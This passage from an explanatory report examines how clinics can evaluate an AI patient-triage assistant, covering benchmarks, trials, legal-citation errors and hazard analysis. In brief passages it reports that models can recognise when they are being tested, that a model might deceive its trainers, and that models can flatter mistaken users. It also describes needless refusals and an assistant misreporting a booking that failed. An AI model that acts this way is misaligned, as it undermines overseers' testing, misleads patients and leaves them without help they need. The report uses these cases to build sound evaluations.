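| Uses invented tasks, at least in part | 40.7% |
| Takes all its items from whatever data were easy to get | 12.3% |
| Samples at random from a defined set of tasks, at least in part | 17.1% |
| Scores by exact match with a stored answer, at least in part | 81.3% |
| Uses uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results | 16.0% |
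| Presents evidence of its own construct validity | 53.4% |
| Compares its results with a more realistic setting | 31.2% |

Statisticians call the practice in the third row convenience sampling. More benchmarks used it for some of their items, but the paper is inconsistent about how many, giving 27.0 percent once as an additional share and once as the total. Data that are easy to obtain can have hidden regularities. Bean and colleagues give the example of a school mathematics competition that forbids calculators and so uses numbers that make the arithmetic easy. A model's score on those problems does not predict how it will do with awkward numbers. Medical exams have a similar bias. Their questions are written to have one defensible answer and to include the facts needed to reach it, whereas patients' messages often have neither.

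Few of the benchmark papers used statistical tests, so readers of most of them cannot tell whether one model's two-point lead over another is more than luck. About 78 percent of the papers defined what they were measuring, but the reviewers judged nearly half of those definitions to be contested. "Harmlessness" is one contested concept. A clinic that reads "safe in medical conversations" in a developer's report should check how the report defines "safe," because the definition may cover refusing to help with poisoning but not failing to recognize a stroke.

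These percentages are less precise than their decimals suggest. Two reviewers independently coded a sample of 46 papers, and their agreement, corrected for chance, was 0.52 on a scale where 1 is perfect. The review also stops in 2024 and covers academic benchmarks, so its findings can't be extended to the private tests that model developers now run. It does show that a clinic cannot assume a published benchmark satisfies even the first premise.

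### A trial with members of the public

Andrew Bean, the review's first author, also led a randomised trial at Oxford that directly tested the second and third premises (Nature Medicine, 2026). The researchers gave 1,298 UK adults written medical scenarios and asked them what might be wrong and what the person should do, with options from staying at home to calling an ambulance. Some participants could consult one of three language models (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+). A control group used whatever they would normally use at home, such as a search engine. The researchers also gave the scenarios straight to the models.

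On their own, the models named a relevant condition in 95 percent of cases, while people using the models did so in 34 percent. The models chose the right course of action 56 percent of the time on their own, compared with 44 percent for people using them. *Healthcare LLM Benchmarks Are Only as Good as Their Explicit Assumptions* (Raman, Cortes-Gomez and colleagues, 2026) summarises the result as showing that people with a model did no better than people without one.

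For the patient assistant, the figures on urgency advice matter more than the fall from 95 to 34 percent in diagnosis, which has attracted the most attention. The assistant's job is to judge urgency, and its specification forbids it to name a diagnosis. Even when tested without patients, the models misjudged urgency in 44 cases out of 100. A clinic that had seen only the 95 percent figure would have missed this problem, but a simple benchmark of urgency advice would have revealed it.

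The trial is limited by its participants, who were healthy people working from a script, and by its models, which date from 2024 and are several generations behind current ones. Someone with real chest pain may describe it better than an actor, or much worse. A current model would probably judge urgency better on its own, and it may be better at asking for what a patient has left out. It is harder to guess how much performance would still be lost when patients use the model.

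### Where the 61 points went

Raman and colleagues used the trial's data to relax the assumptions behind the 95 percent figure one at a time. They did this only for naming conditions, so their breakdown does not cover urgency.

They first replaced the doctors' complete descriptions with messages that the participants had written, still as a single prompt, and the models' accuracy fell to 83 percent. Then they looked at back-and-forth conversations in place of single prompts, and it fell to 64 percent. The remaining drop, to 34 percent, lies between the models' performance in conversation and the answers that the participants finally gave. In percentage points:

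95 − 34 = 12 + 19 + 30

If no participant found the right condition without the model's help, participants failed to adopt the model's correct answer in 30 of every 64 conversations in which it had reached one.

Raman and colleagues call the assumptions behind the first two losses "task assumptions". These assumptions concern whether the conversations in the test resemble those in use, and an evaluator can check them from conversations alone. Formally, a task assumption is one that an evaluator can test through the hypothesis P_B = P_D, where P_B is the joint distribution of prompts and responses in the benchmark and P_D is the one in deployment. If the clinic's patients write shorter and vaguer messages than those in the benchmark, an evaluator can find this out by comparing the two sets, and somebody can build a better benchmark from the patients' messages.

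"Outcome assumptions" concern what happens after the model has answered. Anyone who relies on a benchmark that scores the model's answer assumes that the person will adopt it. They may also assume that a convenient measure stands in for the outcome people care about. In one 2026 trial, for example, health workers judged notes written with a model's help to be better, but did not direct tests to the right patients any more accurately. Prompts and responses alone don't contain the information needed to check these assumptions, so the clinic has to observe what people do.

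On these figures, a perfect benchmark of patient conversations would have closed 31 points of the 61-point gap. It would have predicted 64 percent, while the service would have achieved 34 percent.

A benchmark can include a simulated patient, played by a second language model that chats with the assistant and then decides what to do. The Oxford researchers tried this, and the simulated patients did not predict the failures they saw with people. That result comes from one simulation with 2024 models, and better simulations may come. But evaluators can only find out whether simulated patients ignore advice as often as real ones do by studying real patients, which is the experiment the simulation was supposed to replace.

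The even split should not be treated as a general rule. Raman and colleagues present it as an illustration from one trial. The sizes of the two task losses depend on the order in which the researchers relaxed the assumptions, although the total of 31 does not. The 30 points are a remainder, so they include the effects of anything the analysis did not measure. Product design can also change the size of this remainder. The participants had to pick an answer out of a long conversation, while the patient assistant shows one of four levels on the screen, so its users are less likely to miss the answer. Some patients who read "call an ambulance" will still decide to wait until morning, and a follow-up message asking whether they have called might get a few of them to do so.

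### Putting the assumptions on a card

Raman and colleagues propose that benchmark publishers also publish a BenchmarkCard, a short form that records the benchmark's built-in assumptions. The designers fill in the factual part once. Each organisation that wants to rely on the benchmark then adds a column to record whether each entry holds for its own use. Here is a shortened version of their card for the Oxford benchmark, with a column for the patient assistant.

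| Question on the card | The benchmark | The patient assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Who wrote the cases? | Three doctors, with four more reviewing | Patients write their own messages |
| Do the cases contain everything needed? | Yes | Often not |
| One prompt or a conversation? | One prompt | Up to ten questions |
| Who makes the final decision? | The model | The patient |
| What does the score count? | Correct conditions and correct advice on what to do | The clinic cares where patients go and what happens to them |

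The first three rows are task assumptions and the last two are outcome assumptions, so the card also shows what kind of evidence is missing. For the first three, the clinic could collect a sample of messages from consenting patients, run the assistant on them and see how far the score drops. If it drops a lot, the clinic can change the assistant's questions and try again. The last two rows call for a behavioural study or a randomised trial, which is worth paying for only once those losses are small. Raman and colleagues call this staged evaluation, by analogy with the phases of a drug trial.

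They have not tested whether people who use the cards make better decisions. A competent clinic probably already knows that patients write differently from doctors, but it would not have known that accuracy fell more when moving from one prompt to a conversation (19 points) than when moving from doctors' wording to patients' wording (12 points). A clinic with a small budget can use this kind of ranking to decide where to look first.

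### Results on more realistic tests

The Oxford trial makes language models look poor at medicine, but several studies of newer models suggest the opposite. Those studies used tests much harder than an exam.

Microsoft's diagnostic system, MAI-DxO, has the most striking result. *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (Nori, Daswani and colleagues, 2025) describes the benchmark, which uses 304 difficult cases that the New England Journal of Medicine published between 2017 and 2025. The doctor or AI being tested first sees two or three sentences about the patient, and can then ask questions, order medical tests or commit to a diagnosis. A "gatekeeper", a language model with the full case file, reveals findings only in reply to specific requests and does not interpret them. A second language model compares the final diagnosis with the published one on a five-point scale. A 4 or 5 counts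 as correct because the patient's treatment would stay largely the same.

This design fixes much of what is wrong with an exam, because the test-taker has to find the relevant facts instead of receiving them already selected by the question's author. In one case, a patient in hospital for alcohol withdrawal had drunk hand sanitiser. OpenAI's o3 model, used without Microsoft's MAI-DxO system, raised a reaction to antibiotics as a possible cause, ordered a brain scan and gave the wrong diagnosis. MAI-DxO, which runs a model through a discussion among five simulated doctors, raised poisons available in a hospital as a possible cause early on and asked the patient about sanitiser.

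The researchers also checked the gatekeeper and the automatic judge. Doctors reviewed 508 of the gatekeeper's replies, flagged eight as possible problems and concluded that none had given away the diagnosis. In-house doctors regraded 112 diagnoses and disagreed with the automatic judge on five, four of which they thought it had graded too strictly.

The version in Science came out on 22 October 2026. According to Yildirim (2026), in *Microsoft Says Its New AI Is More Than Twice as Good at...*, MAI-DxO diagnosed 83.2 percent of the journal cases correctly, compared with 36.1 percent for generalist physicians who had reference materials. On a separate set of emergency department admissions, MAI-DxO scored 80.3 percent and physicians scored 46.8 percent. The system did best with OpenAI's GPT-5, and its results improved in additional tests with GPT-5.5.

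The size of the lead over physicians depends on the comparison group. The physicians scored about 22 percent on the journal cases without reference materials, and about 14 points higher when they could look things up, as doctors do every day. The researchers expect the gap to narrow further against specialists. Even so, a weak comparison group alone cannot explain a 33-point lead on emergency admissions, and a clinic would be wrong to conclude from the Oxford trial that language models cannot reason about patients.

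A study from Harvard Medical School and Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center, also in Science, tested OpenAI's o1-preview on real emergency department records. Michigan Public's *In real-world test, an AI model did better than doctors at diagnosing patients* (2026) gives an example in which a patient with a blood clot in the lungs improved and then got worse. The medical team suspected that the medicine was failing, but the AI, which had read the patient's records, correctly proposed inflammation of the heart linked to a history of lupus. o1-preview was released in 2024, so newer models may well do better. Jiang, Ibrahim and Teo (2026), in *A Rubric Landscape for Evaluating Clinical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, report that it matched or exceeded physicians at triage from text and at reasoning under uncertainty, but that it worked from text alone, without anything a doctor notices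 at the bedside.

These findings are compatible with the Oxford trial. In both Science studies, the model received information in clinical language from a gatekeeper or staff notes, whereas in the Oxford trial it received information from lay people and had to get its answer across to them. The models may be better than most doctors at working out what is wrong once somebody competent has written the facts down, but nobody does that for the patient assistant.

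### What simulated cases leave out

The most serious flaw in Microsoft's journal cases is that they include no healthy people. Nori and colleagues state that none of the patients turned out to be well or to have something harmless, so they could not measure false positives, where the system finds an illness that is not there. The emergency set is closer to daily practice, but it includes only patients the hospital admitted, not those it sent home.

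A triage test made up only of emergencies doesn't measure how often an assistant sends people to hospital unnecessarily. Suppose 1,000 people contact the clinic and 20 of them have an emergency. Assistants A and B each recognise 19 of the 20 and send them to hospital, so both would score 95 percent on the test. But A also sends 10 of the other 980 people, while B sends 196. About two in three of the people A sends to hospital need to be there, compared with fewer than one in eleven for B, and the emergency department would soon stop trusting B's referrals.

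Simulated cases also make information easy to get. When somebody asked for a test that the published case did not mention, the gatekeeper generated a plausible result, so every test was available at once and every question got a clear answer. Nori and colleagues note that a practical system would also have to consider the risk and discomfort of a procedure, the wait for results while a patient deteriorates, and whether the local hospital can do the test at all. Microsoft's reported savings of a half to two thirds of the cost are estimates from the simulation. The patient assistant cannot order scans, so the most relevant variant of MAI-DxO is the one restricted to asking questions.

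After testing the system on cases, the next step is to test it in a hospital. Yildirim reports that, as of October, Microsoft planned to begin testing at Beth Israel Deaconess in Boston within a couple of months. A study there could show whether the system helps hospital staff with their patients. It would not show how a person alone at home with a phone would fare.

### Rubrics that score the whole answer

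Some newer health benchmarks score the model's whole reply. In the best known, HealthBench, which OpenAI released in 2025, doctors wrote a rubric, or list of criteria, for each conversation. One criterion might award points for telling a patient with a heavy arm to call an ambulance, and another deduct points for suggesting that she wait until morning. A language model checks the reply against each criterion. This suits the patient assistant far better than multiple choice does, because a reply can recommend the right level of urgency but put that advice after five paragraphs of reassurance.

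The total can still mislead if points for small merits can make up for a dangerous omission. Suppose a rubric has 20 minor criteria worth one point each and two critical ones, covering steps that could save the patient, worth five each. A reply that meets 18 of the minor criteria and neither of the critical ones gets 18 points out of 30, or 60 percent. If the benchmark ignores the weights, the same reply scores 18 out of 22, or 82 percent. Neither score shows that the reply missed both critical criteria.

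Jiang and colleagues describe a 2026 study by Ismail and colleagues, in which clinicians wrote five scenarios with 184 weighted criteria. Leading models met 80 to 90 percent of the simple, low-stakes criteria but only 32 to 42 percent of the ones essential to safety. On more than half of the essential criteria, every model failed. The study used only five scenarios, all deliberately difficult, so the percentages are weak evidence of how models would perform with ordinary patients. The gap is still worrying, because a clinic would want models to do best on the essential criteria. Jiang and colleagues recommend capping the total score at a fixed level for any reply that misses a critical criterion, whatever else it gets right.

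Tests that follow a case step by step have exposed another weakness. In a 2026 study by Rao and colleagues, which the same review describes, 21 leading models worked through 29 standard cases in stages. They did best at the final diagnosis and worst at the beginning, when they tended to settle on one possibility instead of keeping several open. A patient assistant works only at the beginning of a case, without blood tests, and never sees the final diagnosis, so a high score for final diagnoses measures performance at a stage it doesn't reach.

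### Contamination and models that recognise tests

Outsiders cannot easily check whether a benchmark score is inflated. One possible cause is contamination, where a model's training data includes benchmark data, so the model can score well by reproducing memorized answers. Benchmarks that reuse old exam questions are especially vulnerable because copies of the questions are all over the internet. Selective reporting can also inflate scores. Kearns cites a 2025 analysis of Chatbot Arena, a leaderboard on which users vote for the better of two answers. The analysis found that companies had distorted the comparison by publishing only some of their models' results.

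Testing a model on material newer than its training data is one way to guard against memorised answers. Nori and colleagues kept their 56 most recent cases hidden until they had finished designing MAI-DxO, and most of those cases appeared after the underlying models' training data ended. MAI-DxO did about as well on them as on the older cases, which is good evidence that the preprint's results did not come from memorisation. But a model trained in 2026 may have read cases from 2024 and 2025, so each new generation of models has to be tested on new cases.

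A model may also recognise that it is being tested, even if it has never seen the questions. In 2025 Joe Needham and colleagues gave leading models 1,000 prompts and transcripts and asked which came from tests and which from real use. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro separated them with an AUROC of 0.83, compared with 0.92 for people and 0.5 for guessing. A model's ability to recognise tests makes its good behaviour in them weaker evidence of how it will behave with patients, though it does not prove that the model behaves differently when tested. This matters most for safety tests, because their scenarios are often easy to spot.

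A clinic can reduce both problems by making its own test from past calls, removing the patients' identities but keeping their spelling and half-finished sentences. It should keep the cases off the internet and check that its contract forbids the supplier to train on anything the clinic sends. A few hundred cases would be a tiny benchmark by research standards, but they would come from the clinic's own patients, and the model would have had little chance to learn the answers.

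## Failure modes and the harm they do

When the clinic runs its own cases through the assistant, some of the advice will be wrong. The clinic can't learn from a count of wrong answers what went wrong, who could get hurt or what to change. Safety engineers have separate terms for these things. Khlaaf wants AI developers to use the terms as engineers do, and takes several of her definitions from ISO/IEC/IEEE 24765, a standard vocabulary for software engineering.

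An error is a human action, or a state of the system, that produces an incorrect result. A fault is the form an error takes in the software. A failure happens when the system cannot do a required job, or cannot do it within its specified limits. A failure mode is the way it fails. A failure can create a hazard (a condition that can lead to harm), and the risk depends on how likely and how severe the harm is.

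Suppose someone at the company writes in the assistant's instructions that a heavy arm usually means a strained muscle. Writing that sentence is the error, and the sentence itself is the fault. The failure comes only when a patient mentions her heavy arm and the assistant tells her to rest at home. The failure mode is advice less urgent than the patient needs. The hazard is that someone having a heart attack now believes she can wait. If her daughter, a nurse, drives her to hospital anyway, the failure does no harm.

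Some failures, such as a misspelled name in a greeting, create no hazard. A hazard can also arise when every part of the software works as specified. If the assistant correctly tells 30 patients to see a doctor today and the clinic has only 10 appointments left, 20 of those patients are at risk.

CEN-CENELEC's draft European standard, *AI Risk Management* (2026), would require each provider to set objective criteria for acceptable risk, but it does not specify an acceptable level. Article 15 of the AI Act does not give clinics a number either.

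### Random failures, systematic failures and FMEA

Hardware often fails at random. A component wears out or radiation damages it, and the maker can measure how often this happens by watching thousands of identical components. Software failures are systematic. They come from the design, such as two parts of a program changing the same variable at once, and recur under the same conditions until somebody changes the design.

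Language models blur the distinction between random and systematic failures, because most products choose each word partly at random. The same message can get good advice on one attempt and bad advice on another. The model's tendency to go wrong on that message is still systematic, and this affects which safeguards work. Adding a second identical sensor protects well against random wear because the two rarely break on the same day, but a second copy of the same model may well misread the same message.

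Failure modes and effects analysis (FMEA) is a standard method for examining parts. *An Analysis of Early-Stage Functional Safety Analysis Methods* (2025) sets out the usual procedure. The analyst lists what the system must do, asks how each part could fail to do it, and traces the causes and effects. The analyst then scores each failure mode for severity, frequency and difficulty of detection, and multiplies the three scores to get a "risk priority number". Failure modes with the highest numbers come first.

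Khlaaf considers FMEA unsuitable for learned models. It requires engineers to know what each part should do and how often it breaks, and it can miss failures that arise only when the parts work together. She suspects that the term "software FMEA" has misled AI researchers, because it typically refers to work on low-level programmable controllers. The method is especially unsuited to a language model, which has no separate part for chest pain that an analyst could examine.

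Her point about failure rates needs a qualification, because a systematic failure still occurs at some rate if its trigger does. Suppose a model always attributes a heavy arm to a strained muscle, and three in every 1,000 patients at a clinic are having a heart attack that they describe as a heavy arm. The model will then miss three heart attacks per 1,000 patients there, but 30 per 1,000 at a heart clinic where such patients are ten times as common. Because the rate depends on the patients as well as the model, the model developer cannot print it on a data sheet as a chip maker can.

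Researchers who adapt FMEA to machine learning value it as a systematic way to look for problems. *Beyond the ML Model* (2023) describes earlier proposals to use it in internal audits and to find fairness failures, and applies it to the development of a text-to-image model. Khlaaf's objection doesn't rule out this use, because an analyst can ask how each step might go wrong without knowing how often it does. The clinic could examine the steps of a conversation this way: asking about symptoms, looking up a reference, choosing an urgency level, displaying it and alerting a nurse.

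The scoring is harder to defend. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025) gives an example in which a model learns to deceive the people who train it. It rates the severity "catastrophic" and the occurrence "low but non-zero", and concludes that the criticality is extreme. "Low but non-zero" describes nearly anything that could happen, so severity alone determines the criticality.

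Multiplying scores can also rank failures in the wrong order. For example, a missed emergency that scores 10 for severity, 2 for occurrence and 2 for detection has a product of 40. A badly worded greeting that scores 2, 5 and 5 has a product of 50, so it ranks higher.

### Analysing control instead of parts

System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) starts from the harm and works backwards. It was developed from the engineer Nancy Leveson's model of accidents. In that model, as *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026) summarises it, most accidents in complex, software-intensive systems begin with unsafe interactions and inadequate control rather than with a broken component.

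The analyst first names the losses to avoid and the hazards that could lead to them, then draws a diagram of who or what controls what. In *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (2025), the controllers may be people, teams, computer programs or AI agents. Next, the analyst asks how each control action could become unsafe. *From Hazard Identification to Controller Design* (2025) lists the possibilities to check: the action may be absent, incorrect, mistimed, out of sequence, too long or cut short. Finally, the analyst works out what could cause each unsafe action.

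One control action of the patient assistant is to alert a nurse. The assistant might promise the patient a call but send no alert, or send the alert under another patient's name. It might alert the nurse before telling the patient to call an ambulance, so that the patient waits for the nurse. The alert might vanish from the screen before anyone reads it. The nurse might see the alert and assume an ambulance is on its way. In that last case no part is broken, so a method that looks for broken parts could easily overlook it.

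STPA takes a lot of work. According to *An LLM-Integrated Framework for Completion, Management, and Tracing of STPA* (2025), a small system with five components and 20 control actions can produce 80 unsafe control actions and 320 scenarios. STPA does not deal with likelihood, as *From plane crashes to algorithmic harm* (2022) notes in comparing it with FMEA, so it does not help rank these actions and scenarios. The clinic can use STPA to find hazards in the conversation and the handover, but it has to test the assistant to find out how often the model makes errors that can lead to them.

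### Invented facts and false support

A language model that lacks a fact may invent one. The evidence for this is unusually good in law, because false citations end up in court records. *Commit or Abstain?* (Demir, 2026) reports that one public tracker lists 2,203 court matters involving material invented by AI, 1,264 of them from 2026. In 933 of the 2,203, someone cited a real authority for a claim it does not support.

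A case that doesn't exist is easy to catch because a search of a legal database finds nothing. The same search won't reveal that a real case fails to support the claim, and according to *Epistemic Trustworthiness in Generative AI* (2026), noticing this can require substantial legal analysis. Such citations can also be far more common than nonexistent ones. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) examined 5,140 citations from 15 models and found that 45.2 percent named a real rule that did not support the claim, while 1.6 percent named a rule that did not exist. Checking only whether each rule existed would have caught about one in 29 of the bad citations. The share of correct citations ranged from 90.3 percent for GPT-5.4 to 23.1 percent for the weakest model.

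Software can do some of the checking. Liu, Stammbach and Henderson (2026), in *Who Checks the Citations?*, collected 1,300 excerpts from legal briefs with errors inserted. GPT-5, working in several steps, caught 84.4 percent of the errors. Its F1 score, which combines the share of errors caught with the share of alarms that were correct, was 55.0 percent. If both figures cover the same excerpts, about six in ten of its alarms were false. A lawyer who gets that many false alarms may stop reading them, though newer models probably do better.

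The best-known test of commercial legal research tools is *Hallucination-Free* (2025), by Magesh and colleagues at Stanford. It found that LexisNexis's Lexis+ AI answered 65 percent of queries accurately and Westlaw's tool 42 percent. The tools gave invented or unsupported answers to 17 and 33 percent of queries respectively, as LawNext's *In Redo of Its Study, Stanford Finds Westlaw's AI Hallucinates* (2024) reported when the results first came out. LLRX's *Tracking hallucination marketing claims from legal tech vendors* (2026) calls the study good but outdated, because the tools have become much better. They still invent things, and the main vendors have mostly stopped claiming that they don't. LexisNexis changed "Hallucination-Free" to "Trustworthy" in the title of a blog post that a lawyer's side had quoted in a case where the court fined the lawyer $3,500.

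Later tests have produced conflicting results about how good the tools are. For Vals AI's *VLAIR*, lawyers and law librarians graded answers to 200 US legal research questions without knowing their source. Three legal AI products and ChatGPT scored 74 to 78 percent, while lawyers working without generative AI scored 69 percent. The largest vendors did not take part, and participants could withdraw before publication, so the products tested may be better than average.

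*Benchmarking Legal RAG* (Afane, Hariri and colleagues, 2026) tested tools from the two largest vendors on a harder task, comparing unemployment insurance law across US states. On 1,647 yes-or-no questions, Westlaw AI was right 58 percent of the time and Lexis+ AI 64 percent, but they failed in opposite ways. Westlaw AI found 91 percent of the provisions that existed, but half of its "yes" answers were wrong. Lexis+ AI was right in 69 percent of its "yes" answers but found only 29 percent of the provisions. A lawyer can read the statute that Westlaw AI cites and see that it is irrelevant, but has no citation to check when Lexis+ AI misses a provision.

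The comparison is flawed because its answer key, which came from government lawyers, had gaps. The Stanford researchers' own tool, STARA, seemed to report 181 provisions that didn't exist, but 135 of them were real laws that the lawyers had missed. Correcting the key raised STARA's accuracy from 83 to 92 percent. The researchers corrected the key only for STARA, so the 92 percent can't be compared with the vendors' scores. On three sample questions, five of the 47 provisions that Westlaw AI seemed to have invented turned out to be real, which suggests that a full correction would raise its accuracy much less than STARA's.

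None of this gives a reliable trend. *From Process to Evidence* (2026) observes that studies of legal AI appear slowly and measure different tasks, so a law firm can learn from them which failures to look for, but not how often to expect them in the product it is about to buy.

### What the answer leaves out

Omissions are harder to notice than inventions, because nothing in the answer looks wrong. To detect them, somebody has to write down what a good answer must contain before reading the model's answer.

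Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues did this on a large scale in *First, do NOHARM* (2025). They started from 100 cases in which a primary care doctor had asked a Stanford specialist for written advice, and changed details to protect the patients. They then listed 4,249 possible actions, such as ordering a urine test or starting an antibiotic. Three doctors rated each action on a nine-point scale for whether it was appropriate and how much harm could follow from taking it wrongly or leaving it out. An automatic grader then checked which actions a model's advice contained.

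In the mid-2026 revision of their study, Wu and colleagues found that advice from 20 recent language models and four clinical search tools had the potential for severe harm in 2.9 to 24.6 percent of cases, depending on the system. Omissions made up more than 80 percent of the severe errors. Every system did better than a hypothetical adviser who recommends nothing, which had the potential for severe harm in 37 percent of cases. This comparison is relevant to patients who would otherwise wait months for a specialist.

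The percentages describe what could happen if a doctor treated the advice as complete and did nothing else, so they do not predict how many patients would be hurt. The grader was strict and often counted an action as missing if the model had only implied it. Many omissions concerned counselling and follow-up, which a model may not have treated as part of the task. The strictness suits the patient assistant, though, because a patient who reads "rest at home" will not know when to call an ambulance unless the advice says so.

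OpenEvidence, which had a tool in the study, objected to it after a competitor came top. Its chief executive told Lazarus (2026, *A new medical AI study found the same flaw*) that a rigorous study does not let AIs with perfect memories ask for re-tests. Wu and colleagues kept 70 percent of the cases private and showed that a model which had memorised the public cases would do much worse on the private ones. This comparison would not detect a company that had stored the private cases during a first test. The researchers asked the makers of the clinical tools not to retain any data, and relied on them to comply.

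In a randomised study, 101 doctors each handled six cases, with or without AI. Doctors with access to AI did better, but they often left out the model's good suggestions. Combining all the model's suggestions with the doctors' own plans would have beaten both. In a separate experiment, advice improved by an average of 2.6 points more when a model from another company reviewed it than when the model reviewed its own work. We would expect this if copies of a model share systematic faults.

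*IatroBench* (2026), a preregistered study, scored harm from omissions separately from harm from wrong advice. Omissions did more harm in all six models. GPT-5.2 averaged 1.13 for omissions and 0.09 for wrong advice, while Llama 4 Maverick averaged 2.28 and 0.60. Claude Opus averaged 0.79 and 0.16, but an Opus model also did the scoring, so its low omission score is somewhat suspect.

Omission rates can depend heavily on which model a developer picks. In *Patient-Facing Radiology Communication with LLMs*, all the models explained medical terms almost perfectly, but on questions about how certain a diagnosis was, GPT-4o mini left out something important in 30.2 percent of answers and Grok in 0.2 percent. Testing only how well the models explained terms would have missed this difference.

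### Inconsistency, agreement, refusal and wrong actions

A tester can find inconsistent answers by repeating a question or changing something that should not affect the answer. Afane and colleagues asked Lexis+ AI 24 questions twice, once for all states together and once for three states at a time, and 12 answers changed. Westlaw AI answered "yes" all 48 times but was wrong on seven of the 24 questions, so a clinic should not assume that consistent advice is correct.

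Models may also agree with a user who is mistaken, which researchers call sycophancy. A patient who writes "it's only heartburn" may lead the assistant to treat it as heartburn. The clinic can run each test case with and without the patient's own explanation and count how often the explanation makes the advice less urgent. Vals AI accidentally tested this when one of its questions named the wrong jurisdiction. Three of the four AI products noticed the error, as did the lawyers, but one question is far too few to estimate a rate.

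Needless refusals are easy to overlook in a summary of results because they contain no false statements. In Demir's test of 5,314 legal passages, a provider's content filter refused only one, from a criminal case. But refusals may cluster on particular subjects, so a criminal lawyer might get more of them than a tax lawyer, and a patient describing sexual assault or heavy bleeding might get more than one with a cough. A tester should therefore write ordinary cases that contain alarming words and count refusals by subject.

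When a model can use tools, what it says it did can differ from what it actually did. The assistant might write "I have booked you for 3 pm" after the calendar rejected the booking, or book the right time for the wrong patient. The tester has to compare the conversation with the calendar's record, because the conversation alone will not show these errors. STPA's list of unsafe control actions can help the tester decide which situations to try.

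### Equal accuracy, unequal harm

Suppose 1,000 people contact a service and 60 of them have an emergency. Assistant A recognises all 60 but sends 50 healthy people to hospital. Assistant B sends no healthy people to hospital but tells 50 of the 60 people with emergencies to stay at home. Both give bad advice to 50 people, so both are 95 percent accurate. The 50 people A wrongly sends to hospital spend an evening in a waiting room, and a few have unnecessary tests, but some of the 50 people B wrongly tells to stay at home die.

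Severity weights put this difference into the score. Wu and colleagues give mild, moderate and severe harms the weights 1, 8 and 24. If a needless hospital visit is mild and a missed emergency severe, the totals are:

A: 50 × 1 = 50

B: 50 × 24 = 1,200

Weights can produce absurd results too. An assistant that sent all 1,000 people to hospital would make 940 needless referrals and score 940, which is better than B. A fixed weight counts the 900th needless visit the same as the first, although by then the emergency department is full and people with real emergencies are waiting behind healthy ones. So the clinic should look at missed emergencies and needless referrals separately, as well as any weighted total. Wu and colleagues chose the weights because the ranking of the models stayed stable around those values, so the weight of 24 does not measure how much worse a severe harm is.

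Demir applies the same idea to legal citations. He gave models passages from court opinions with the summary of a cited case removed, and asked them to choose the missing summary from a list or answer "none of these". "None" was correct for 1,670 of the 5,314 passages. Six general language models chose a summary anyway in 38 to 86 percent of those cases. Jev, a model that returns a probability for each option instead of writing text, did so in 30 percent. But Jev also answered "none" in 26 percent of the cases where the right summary was on the list, compared with fewer than 8 percent for the general models.

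Which is better depends on what each mistake costs. Demir's score is

cost = k × wrong citations + needless reviews

where k is the number of needless reviews that are as bad as one wrong citation. Compared with Gemini 3.8 Flash, the most cautious of the general models, Jev made about 129 fewer wrong citations when no summary was right, and caused at least 660 more needless reviews when one was. On these two counts alone, Jev is the better choice only if k is above about five. (The calculation leaves out cases where a model picked a wrong summary although the right one was there.) Demir knows of no measurement of k for legal research. A lawyer who could face a fine would probably set it well above five, and a student looking for background reading might set it at one.

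### A hazard table for the patient assistant

The table lists one example of each failure mode. It uses Khlaaf's severity categories, in which "catastrophic" includes death and "major" covers injury to a few people. The likelihoods, per 1,000 conversations, are invented first guesses that the clinic would replace with test results.

| What goes wrong | Worst likely harm | Likelihood | How to detect it | Safeguard |
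|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leaves out a question about a warning sign and advises rest | Catastrophic | 1–10 | Past calls with known outcomes, and a doctor's list of required questions | Ordinary software asks the emergency questions first |
| Accepts "it's only heartburn" | Catastrophic | 1–10 | Each case with and without the patient's explanation | The same emergency questions, whatever the patient believes |
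| Gives different levels for the same symptoms | Catastrophic | 10–50 | Ten runs of each case | Use the most urgent of three answers |
| Invents a normal test result | Catastrophic | Under 1 | Comparison with the patient's record | Block all statements about test results |
| Promises a nurse's call but sends no alert | Catastrophic | Under 1 | Comparison with the alert log | Show the promise only after the nurse's screen confirms the alert |
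| Refuses to discuss bleeding | Major | 1–5 | Ordinary cases with alarming words | Pass every refusal to a nurse |

Several of these safeguards make the advice more cautious, which will increase needless referrals, so the clinic also has to track those. Safeguards can also fail. *From Hazard Identification to Controller Design* gives the example of an output check that suppresses correct answers. A filter that stops the assistant from naming diagnoses could block "this may be a heart attack, call an ambulance" and leave the patient with an empty screen.

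### When nobody knows the likelihood

Since the likelihoods are guesses, one can object that the table only makes them look rigorous. Khlaaf concedes much of this. She calls estimating the probability of failure in AI-based systems an open problem and leaves it outside her framework, although her risk index requires a likelihood for every hazard. In her example of a biased language model, she rates the likelihood "occasional", which covers anything from one in 1,000 to one in ten.

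Likelihood scores can be unreliable even with years of records. *A method for empirically validating FMEA RPN scores* compared published scores with one radiation clinic's own data. For inaccurate outlines drawn during treatment planning, the published scores were 6 for occurrence and 5 for detection, but the clinic's data gave 10 for both. The clinic had counted every error, including trivial ones outside the treated area, while the published scores covered only errors serious enough to affect the patient. Multiplying by severity gave similar products, about 200 and 186, so anyone who looked only at the products would have missed the disagreement. The clinic with the patient assistant should therefore define what counts as a failure before it estimates how often one happens.

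*From nuclear safety to LLM security* (2025) collects safety strategies that don't require estimating the probability of failure, such as building a system stronger than necessary, making it fail safely, and dividing it so that damage cannot spread. For example, if the model does not reply within 20 seconds, the screen can show the emergency and nurses' telephone numbers. The clinic should build this in however often the model stalls.

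But the clinic cannot decide everything by severity, because almost any failure could conceivably kill someone. It also needs to estimate how often a failure will happen, though a range is often enough. Suppose it expects 20,000 conversations a year and believes only that the assistant will skip a vital question somewhere between once in 10,000 conversations and once in 100. That means between two and 200 failures a year. If the fixed emergency questions take two weeks to program, they are worth adding even for two failures a year. Paying nurses to read every conversation might be worthwhile for 200 but not for two, so the clinic should spend its testing budget on getting a better estimate for that decision.

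The clinic has no range for a failure that nobody has thought of. It can open the service to a few patients at first, during hours when a nurse is on duty, and add a row to the table for each new kind of failure that occurs.

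## Robustness to changed inputs and conditions

Robustness is the degree to which a model's performance holds when its inputs or conditions change. So far the clinic has tested the assistant on a set of cases, each in one wording, but patients will describe the same symptom, such as a heavy arm, in many other ways. The clinic may also open a branch in a district with older patients, and somebody may try to trick the assistant into recommending morphine.

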